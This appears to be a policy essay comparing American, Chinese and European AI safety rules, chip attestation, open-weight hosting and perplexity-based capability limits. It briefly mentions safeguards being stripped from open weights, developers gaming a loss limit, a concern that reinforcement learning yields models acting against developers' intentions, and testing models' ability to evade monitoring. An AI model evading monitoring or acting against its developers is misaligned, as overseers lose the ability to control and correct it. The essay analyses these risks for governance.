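Safety standards depend most on the platform when they rely on chips. Nvidia puts a private key in its H100 chip during manufacture. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware (its built-in software), both signed with the key. The inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. This proves that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it doesn't prove which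 model someone trained on it.

Huawei could build an equivalent, but a software update can't put a secret key into a chip that left the factory without one. A standard that required such keys couldn't take effect until owners replaced the chips that lack them. Inspectors would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. An American inspector would probably be just as suspicious of a certificate from Huawei. Some researchers have proposed monitoring a data centre's network cables instead, using separate devices that inspectors from both sides could examine. Nobody has yet used such devices to enforce an international agreement.

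### One model, many hosts

When a developer releases an open-weight model, control over the model's behaviour passes to whoever runs it. The developer can put conditions in a licence, but it can't monitor or shut down a copy on someone else's machine. People who have the weights can also remove safeguards the developer trained into the model.

The host can add rules as well as remove them. In April 2025 Microsoft released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further, without DeepSeek's cooperation, to answer questions that the original avoided under a Chinese content rule and to give fewer harmful answers. The release is strong evidence against bundling, at least for models with public weights. It also means that a promise from the original developer does less, since it covers only the copies that developer runs.

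*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hosting can change a model. It used last-quarter 2025 records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and sends customers' requests to them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

Hosts mostly charged prices close to the developer's own, but they differed a lot in speed, in how much text they let the model handle at once, and in which features of the standard interface they supported. Some returned the wrong error code or an empty error message when a request failed. Choosing among hosts cut the cost of using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 37.8 per cent, and made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90 per cent faster on average than DeepSeek's own service.

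Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers think choosing a host is worthwhile. They didn't test safety or whether the hosts gave equally good answers, but some of the differences they found could affect safety. For example, if a host cuts off the beginning of a long conversation, the model may lose instructions that the ministry put there. If the ministry counts failures automatically, it will miss those that a host doesn't report properly.

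Hosts can also change the model itself, usually by storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. In 2024, Stanford researchers compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from the Llama weights that Meta had released, and found measurable differences in 11 of the services. A small difference may be harmless, but a regulator can't assume that it is.

A safety certificate should therefore name the host and the date as well as the model. An institute could avoid a full evaluation of each of the 23 hosts by testing the released weights thoroughly once, using a statistical comparison to check that each host serves the same model, and then testing only each host's filters and settings. If the ministry ran DeepSeek on its own chips, it would become a host and need the same check.

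### Gateways between safety regimes

Governments can use several kinds of gateway to connect different safety regimes.

Joint testing is a shared safety practice that already exists. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU founded a network of government AI safety institutes. In one of its exercises, led by Singapore, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Malay and Mandarin. On average, safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and people still had to check the AI graders' output. Testing the same model together also lets the institutes find out whether their methods agree, which they need to know before relying on each other's results. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests. China wasn't among the network's founders, but Chinese researchers can download Inspect too.

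The next step would be for governments to recognise each other's evaluations, as they do in aviation. A similar system already exists for laboratories that test ordinary products. Under an arrangement from 2000, accreditation bodies in more than 100 economies, including the United States and China, accept each other's judgement that a laboratory is competent. Each government still decides whether the laboratory's results satisfy its own laws. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so recognising competent AI testers would suit the industry better than recognising certificates for individual models.

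A common reporting format is much easier to agree on. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a framework that uses 29 criteria to describe AI incidents, only seven of them mandatory. Governments outside the OECD could use the same framework. They might still hide incidents or disagree about what counts as one, but their reports would at least be comparable.

Open agent protocols connect systems at a more technical level. Chinese companies have adopted the Model Context Protocol from the American company Anthropic, including Alibaba, whose cloud service added support for it in 2025. Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. With such protocols, an agent running on Huawei chips can use a database on Amazon's cloud. Exchanging compatible messages doesn't make either system safe, but a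 regulator could require every agent to record these messages in the same format.

### Would an ISO-style label work?

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that laws alone can't connect the different regimes. They want each AI system to carry a "nutrition label", a machine-readable file with standard measurements of bias, energy use and data origins. Regulators in Brussels, Beijing and Washington could then use the same label to judge the system against their own legal thresholds.

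Their main precedent is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The EU's data protection law says in general terms that companies must protect personal data. Many companies use ISO 27001 to turn that requirement into procedures, such as deciding who can see which records and what to do after a breach.

The precedent is weaker than it first appears because ISO 27001 auditors examine how a company manages security, whereas the label would describe how a product behaves. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a model may respond differently to prompts nobody tried during certification. An ISO 27001 certificate also doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the data protection law. The analogy does support a standard for how developers manage risk, and the International Organization for Standardization published one, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023.

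The proposal also lets developers choose which fairness measures to report, as long as they include at least one for all users and one for subgroups, so two complete labels could still not be comparable. None of the three subjects covers whether a model would help someone attack a computer network, the sort of danger that gives governments the strongest reason to cooperate.

Their other precedent, the software bill of materials, seems better to me. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. These lists spread without a treaty after a US presidential order in 2021, because the government began asking its suppliers for them. The Malaysian ministry could likewise refuse to buy from Huawei or Google unless they supplied a completed label. However, a safety score's reliability depends on the test used to produce it, while a buyer can check a list of components against the program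 itself.

Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, is a closer match than either. Around 30 countries, including the United States and Malaysia, recognise each other's certificates. China isn't a member, but Huawei has had products certified through European members. The scheme's membership therefore doesn't follow the boundaries of the technology stacks. But since 2014 members have generally had to recognise certificates only up to the second of seven levels of assurance, unless they have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. A first agreement on AI evaluations might similarly cover only basic tests.

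### Measuring capability with perplexity

A shared limit on AI capabilities needs a measure that competing developers can all use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

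Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

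Before further training, a model's main skill is giving a probability to each token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions using log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that did come next, so a lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity.

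Suppose two models have to predict the phrase "chips are scarce", which takes up 16 bytes of storage. Each has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens:

| | Tokens | Probability of each | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 4 | 0.25 |

Both models gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/16, so they predicted it equally well. But a rule against log-perplexity below 1 would stop Model A and allow Model B. For this reason, *zip2zip* (2025) calls token-level perplexity unsuitable for comparing different tokenisers.

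The last column of the table contains the usual correction, for which *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log-perplexity ÷ ln 2

For Model A, this is (4 ÷ 16) × 0.69 ÷ 0.69, or 0.25. The correction removes most of the problem, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common belief that it removes all of it. One difficulty is that a model can often produce the same phrase from several token sequences, while the standard calculation counts only one.

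*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that bits per byte is biased between scripts, because a common Chinese character takes up three bytes and an English letter takes up one. Suppose a four-character Chinese phrase takes up 12 bytes and its English translation takes up 16. If a model finds them equally hard to predict, at 4 bits each, it scores 0.33 bits per byte in Chinese and 0.25 in English. A shared test would therefore also need to set the proportion of each language.

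The choice of test text matters even more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 of its models on private code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity on that code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Other companies can't run the same test without seeing OpenAI's code. If OpenAI published the code, other companies could train on it, and the test would no longer measure how well models predict unfamiliar text.

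Even scores from one company may not be comparable over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because how each company's own models change over time matters most at first.

Limits based on each company's own progress would avoid the problem of comparison but create a political one. If every developer agreed to improve its score by no more than a fixed amount, the leader would stay ahead, so Chinese developers, who are behind, would have little reason to agree.

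### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own pretraining loss, but opposed a limit based on loss alone.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

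Kaplan also thinks developers could worsen their loss on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar point with the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives every token containing a Z a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens adds 13.8 to the total loss. If one token in 200 contains a Z, the average loss rises by about 0.07. That would cancel three years of OpenAI's progress at the slower rate, even though the model could be just as good at chemistry.

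His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised another drawback, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Perplexity can also mislead without any reinforcement learning or cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it doesn't always rank the more accurate model higher. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 in two cases, more than it gives any other token. It gets both right, with a log-perplexity of 0.92. Another model gives the right token 0.9 in one case but only 0.3 in the other, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. It gets only one right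 but has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.65.

Kaplan would also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other ways of slowing development, but would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules. That seems right to me, because a score that companies can manipulate may still be a useful warning, especially if outsiders can investigate how they trained the model.

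Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to compare across companies, and California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. But 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A standard based on this threshold would therefore be easy to share but could miss some of the most advanced models.

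Nobody can directly compare the scores published by OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both companies are American. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company used its own data and units. Adding a Chinese developer would make it harder to choose which languages to use, but the other technical problems would be much the same. None of these problems depends on whether a model runs on Nvidia's chips or Huawei's.

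An independent institute could solve several of these problems by keeping a secret text in several languages and running every model on it. It would need the version of each model from before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published that version of V3, so the institute could test it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give the institute access to theirs. A common test could therefore be easier to apply to some Chinese models than to the leading American ones.

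## How far apart are the American, Chinese and European safety rules, and are they hard to change?

Alibaba sells its AI models in China, Europe and the United States, so it faces three sets of safety rules. Chinese officials check what a model says about politics. European officials want to know whether the most powerful models could help someone build a weapon. In the United States, the requirements depend partly on the state.

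A company can obey all these rules unless one government requires what another forbids. Even then, it can often sell a different version of its product in each country. It is stuck only if the conflict concerns something it can't divide, such as a single set of training records.

### Five requirements compared

The EU has the most detailed law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a two-part comparison from the University of Turku. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show they comply with the law in some other way.

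Neither the United States nor China has a comprehensive AI law. American developers' binding duties come mostly from states, especially California. China has a series of narrower measures, including one from 2023 on generative AI services for the public. It also has a nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework.

| Requirement | European Union | United States | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
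| Testing before release | Developers test for systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Voluntary federal tests lasting up to 30 days | Compulsory security assessment for public services that could influence opinion | Overlap, but the tests cover different dangers |
| Security of model weights | Adequate protection | California: describe the protection | General cybersecurity law | EU stricter |
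| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 4 hours for larger network incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | China faster, but definitions differ |
| Transparency | Documents for regulators, public summary of training data | California: public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Algorithm filing, labels on AI-made content | Overlap |
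| Power to stop a model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | No general power, but officials used export controls in June 2026 | Regulators can suspend a service or block a foreign one | Similar power, different grounds |

The rules differ most in the purpose of their tests. Under a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. People then check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The company also needs questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. The standard adds harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent, so that developers can't pass by making a model refuse everything.

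The first group of risks in the Chinese standard concerns threats to the political order. The European code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. American federal testers focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A model could therefore pass the Chinese test and fail the other two. China's non-binding framework discusses weapons and loss of control, so Chinese officials recognise these dangers, but the compulsory tests mostly cover other risks.

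The rules on incident reports differ mainly in how quickly a company must report. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the European code would give the company five days to send a first report. China's four-hour limit would apply if the theft were serious enough and affected a network there. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours for the incidents it covers. These deadlines don't conflict, because a company could meet them all by telling every authority within four hours, though it would need lawyers on call at night.

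California's compute threshold is also ten times Europe's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have extra duties in Europe but none under California's frontier rules. The European code exempts any model from its security rules if the public can already download a more capable one. This exemption will cover more closed models as Chinese developers publish stronger weights.

All three governments can stop a company from offering a model, but none of them can delete the copies people have already downloaded.

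### Where the rules could conflict

Chinese content rules are the most obvious difference, but they seldom conflict with American or European rules. No European or American law requires Alibaba to give Chinese users an uncensored account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so Alibaba can filter such answers in China and allow them elsewhere. American developers mostly avoid the Chinese rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their assistants in mainland China.

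Secrecy rules are harder to reconcile. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model and get access to the model itself. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission asked Alibaba for training records held in Hangzhou, and Beijing treated the Commission as such a body and refused approval, Alibaba couldn't obey both laws. A filter wouldn't solve the problem, though Alibaba could leave the European market.

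American companies might face something similar. The federal government finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it only prevents sharing before release, a company could let European officials test the model afterwards. A permanent ban would conflict with any Commission demand for access. So would an export order like the June one on Fable 5, if it covered European inspectors and the model was still on sale in Europe.

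These are possible conflicts rather than recorded cases. They arise from government secrecy, and a company would face them whichever chips it used. The London think tank Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. But some shared standards don't need such access. Each government could run an agreed test at home and share the results, though the others would have to trust that it had tested the right model.

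### Why institutions resist change

Rules that don't conflict may still be hard to bring together. In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson adapted Arthur's theory of increasing returns to politics. He argued that institutions become harder to change for the same four reasons Arthur had found in technology: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) cites Pierson when warning that governance may respond too slowly to shape AI before its path becomes hard to reverse.

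A government that has paid for offices, staff and testing equipment has a reason to keep using them. According to Chatham House, the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Britain promised its AI institute £100 million over two years. Companies also spend money on compliance teams, but whether this makes them oppose a new rule depends on what that rule would replace.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on compliance in each of three markets, and adapting to a new rule costs $5 million. If the new rule applies in only one market and is slightly simpler, saving $200,000 a year, the company needs 25 years to recover the cost, so it will probably lobby to keep the old rule. If the new rule replaces all three and compliance costs $1 million a year in total, the company saves $2 million a year and recovers the cost in two and a half years. A company may therefore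 support an international standard even if the cost of adapting makes it resist a small national reform.

Auditors and evaluators get better with practice. An evaluator who has tested ten models knows which tricks get round safeguards and which tests give misleading results. Knowing how to find out whether a model can write working attack software is useful under any law, but knowing one regulator's forms is not. An audit firm that relies on those forms for its income would lose business if they changed.

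Coordination matters most to standards committees, because a standard becomes more valuable as laboratories, insurers and suppliers adopt it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards in ten areas to support the AI Act. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover, so suppliers will probably write them into contracts. Changing a standard would then mean changing thousands of contracts. But most of those contracts don't exist yet, because the committees are running late.

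A rule can last because companies expect it to. If they think it is permanent, they hire specialists, redesign their products and train staff, which gives them an interest in keeping it. If they expect the next government to repeal it, they wait. When one rule is repealed, compliance teams also learn not to prepare too early for others that are still in force.

Pierson thought politics was even more prone to path dependence than markets. A bad product loses money, but voters may not notice a bad rule or know whom to blame. Politicians are often reluctant to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive after the next election. Lawmakers also make some institutions hard to change in order to bind their successors. To amend the AI Act, the EU needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of its population.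 An American president, by contrast, can repeal a predecessor's executive order alone.

### What governments have changed since 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 reporting order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months.

The administration then moved back towards testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats it as a major policy change. But Trump had postponed an earlier signing over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final text shortened the review from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft in *President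 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, the review also cannot be interpreted as a licensing requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 temporarily imposed a licensing requirement anyway, under export law. By October, Conner was calling the new system "de facto" licensing. In under two years, American policy had gone from compulsory reporting to no federal requirement, then to tests that are officially voluntary but may not be entirely so in practice.

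The organisation that tests the models was much more stable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began its pre-release testing under Biden and continued it under Trump, with a new name and more emphasis on national security. Davis Wright Tremaine points to the technical expertise concentrated there, which is what we would expect from Pierson's learning mechanism. Set-up costs may now protect the testing too. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the June order, though voluntary in form, creates "significant institutional architecture", including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. A future president could repeal the order quickly but would still have the benchmarks and the people who know how to use them.

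The EU changed its plans more slowly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the committees hadn't finished the technical standards. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would apply from August 2028. In March 2026 the EU's governments and the Parliament each adopted a negotiating position that restored some duties the Commission had wanted to relax and added a ban on AI-made intimate images of people who haven't consented.

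Postponing a rule is a much smaller change than repealing it. The Commission's proposal also did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025. But the delay left companies that had prepared for August 2026 worse off than those that had waited, which may weaken the expectations that make a law last.

The federal government has found state AI laws harder to remove than its own orders. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so California's developers have had to keep complying while the dispute continues.

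China has mostly added rules without removing earlier ones. It amended its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI from January 2026, and in April ten government departments issued trial guidance on ethics reviews. Sun describes the approach as "small steps and targeted cuts". A shared test for dangerous capabilities could fit this approach, because Chinese officials could add it while keeping their content rules.

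Pierson's account therefore fits agencies and statutes better than executive orders. When one person can change a rule, set-up costs and expectations haven't been enough to protect it.

### Does instability make agreement easier?

A president who can change American policy with a signature can agree to something that Congress would never pass. But other governments know that the next president can end the agreement just as easily.

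If Chinese leaders think there is a one-in-five chance each year that the United States will abandon a commitment, they would give it about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years (0.8 to the fifth power). They might still accept a telephone line for reporting accidents, which is inexpensive and could prove worthwhile the first time anyone uses it. They would have much less reason to open China's data centres to inspectors or redesign its chips in return for American promises. American leaders would make a similar calculation about China, where policy changes are even harder for outsiders to foresee.

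Instability therefore favours agreements that require little of either side and help both immediately. Governments could divide more demanding agreements into stages, so that each side takes its next step only after the other has taken one. They could also rely on agencies that tend to survive elections. A monthly exchange of test results between two groups of evaluators is more likely to continue after a change of president than a programme that exists only in a leaders' statement.

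The unpublished American framework makes this harder, because a foreign regulator can't recognise tests whose rules it hasn't seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs only because they trust institutions. Foreign governments have even less reason than Americans to trust American institutions.

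### Rival international forums

Governments discuss AI safety in several organisations, and only some of them include both the United States and China:

| Forum | United States | China | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member | Joint testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Discourages partners from joining | Founder | Cooperation and help for developing countries |
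| UN scientific panel | Voted against the appointment of its members | Supporter | Reports on capabilities and risks |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Open to all UN members | Discussion between governments |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Member, runs the secretariat | Member | Technical standards |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed in 2024 | Hasn't signed | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

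The network's other founders were the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The new name suits a body whose members disagree about regulation but want tests that produce the same results in different laboratories.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before the founding meeting in Shanghai. The organization appeals to poorer countries partly for practical reasons. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China has gained diplomatic ground in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods, while the United States has been wary of multilateral meetings. They suspect that much of China's activity is for show but think it still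 improves the country's reputation.

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although the panel includes both American and Chinese experts. Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more than keep people talking, because it can't overrule powerful members and its habit of seeking consensus tends to produce weak texts. A scientific report doesn't need the same consensus, so the panel could still give governments a shared description of the risks.

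The most useful forum may be the joint committee on AI run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where American, Chinese and European experts write standards together. In 2024 China published a national version of the committee's standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The EU decided that this standard didn't match its law closely enough, mainly because it deals with risks to the organisation more than with the safety of each product. European committees are therefore writing their own standard on quality management. In this case China moved closer to an international safety standard than the EU did, although it was building the most separate technology.

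### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Until 2026, the last official talks on AI between the United States and China had been in May 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume them, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

When Xi visited the White House in September, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the US had proposed the channel for incidents that could affect national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Without agreement on this, the channel may go unused when it's needed, because each government can decide that its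 own accident wasn't serious enough to report.

The agenda later grew to include testing. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall far short of accepting each other's tests, but it would be a first step.

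Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi's 2024 promise was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account explains how one side would check what the other's armed forces do.

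On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants specific deals with Beijing but no international regulator. Together, they make a binding worldwide standard unlikely under his administration, whatever happens to the market for chips.

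The White House had promised a meeting of the new dialogue by November. The Shenzhen summit produced promises from the leaders, which is different from a working session between people who test models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These talks are some of the best evidence on whether a technological split prevents agreement on safety. The American rule that restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own stack. The governments were therefore separating their hardware supplies in the same week that they made safety promises. But the promises are vague and require little, so the talks don't show whether the two governments could agree on a demanding standard under the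 same conditions.

### Hardening blocs or a common core?

Cai expects the three regimes to remain apart. In this account, competition splits the technology, as each power seeks its own chips, data and models. The split then makes the rules diverge and weakens the institutions that could manage shared risks. Cai also expects contests over standards to "lock in within this decade" because developing countries are adopting AI quickly.

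The order of events counts against the first part of this argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The United States didn't impose broad controls on AI chip exports until October 2022. Europe and China had therefore started to write different rules while both still relied heavily on American chips. Differences in political systems explain the different rules better than differences in hardware do. Political differences may also last longer, so this explanation doesn't make full convergence any more likely.

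Cai doesn't think the result has to be dangerous. The article proposes "managed contest", in which the powers keep competing but agree on a few limits, and suggests an emergency line between military AI systems. Five months after the article appeared, the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents. This is the sort of limited cooperation that Cai thought possible between regimes that don't converge, though it isn't the military line Cai had in mind.

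Wong and Fedasiuk worry more about China's influence on other countries. They argue that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards as they spread. They mention a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that covers "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. A foreign regulator that borrowed the whole benchmark would import those political judgements along with useful tests, but it could leave that category out. A country can also use Alibaba's model without using the benchmark. Wong and Fedasiuk say the outcome isn't predetermined, and they want Washington to take part in international negotiations.

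Others see common ground. The second part of Sun's University of Turku comparison finds that all three regimes concentrate on higher-risk uses, require some transparency and are moving towards labels for AI-made content. It concludes that their differences don't rule out later convergence on basic ways of reducing risk. This is fair, but similar principles can hide large differences. For example, regulators in Beijing and Brussels may both want "high-risk" systems tested but disagree about which systems those are.

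The five requirements compared above suggest a more specific core for an agreement: testing powerful models before release, protecting unpublished weights, reporting serious incidents, and telling the authorities how the system works. China already has binding rules on most of these subjects, though they weren't written for catastrophic risks. The hard part of an agreement would be adding dangers such as biological weapons to the tests and deciding who sees the results.

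Governments could also link their rules without making them identical. California's law lets state officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. The Malaysian ministry's contracts could similarly accept any incident report written for European, Chinese or Californian regulators, as long as the ministry gets a copy within four hours.

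### The missing Brussels effect

The EU hoped that other countries and companies would adopt its rules without an agreement. Chatham House says this Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or sought investment from the United States or China, and the EU has also become more worried about competitiveness. But Sun thinks the EU still leads multinational companies to adopt its baseline.

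Some evidence supports Sun's view. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, much as the EU does for high-risk AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the European code, but Meta refused, and the first list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developer. Signing doesn't prove that a company has changed what it does outside Europe.

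Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, gave a reason it might be weak for AI. The effect requires a large market, strict rules and a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different markets. A chemical company may make one formula for the whole world because a second production line costs too much. An AI company can add a filter to its European service within days, or not offer the service in Europe. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

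Some parts of an AI system are harder to vary between markets. A developer usually trains one large model for all its markets and keeps the weights on the same secure systems. If European law requires the developer to test whether that model can help with cyberattacks, or to protect the weights from theft, customers in Malaysia benefit too. The EU's influence abroad should therefore be strongest on testing and security, and weakest on labels, content and what users see on screen.

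## Can a temporary lock-in close the option for good?

A temporary lock-in can prevent a shared safety standard if it lasts until governments can no longer revise their arrangements, for instance because someone has released a dangerous system that nobody can recall. Hardly any of the lock-in around AI looks permanent, since chips wear out, contracts end and presidents repeal each other's orders.

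Whether a temporary lock-in could close the option for good depends on what could end the period in which people can still change their chips, models and laws, and how soon that could happen. Evidence that people can eventually change these things doesn't settle the question.

### How governments could run out of time

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what would stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has a demanding agreement in mind. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let rivals check that they had done so. Fifteen developments could put this out of reach:

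| How hard to reverse | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence, or states refuse inspections |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track, or society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Training becomes much more efficient, or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Efficiency matters because the agreement depends on finding the chips. Training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After five years, matching that model's capability would take about 410 chips at the slowest of those rates (100,000 / 3^5) and one chip at a factor of 10 a year.

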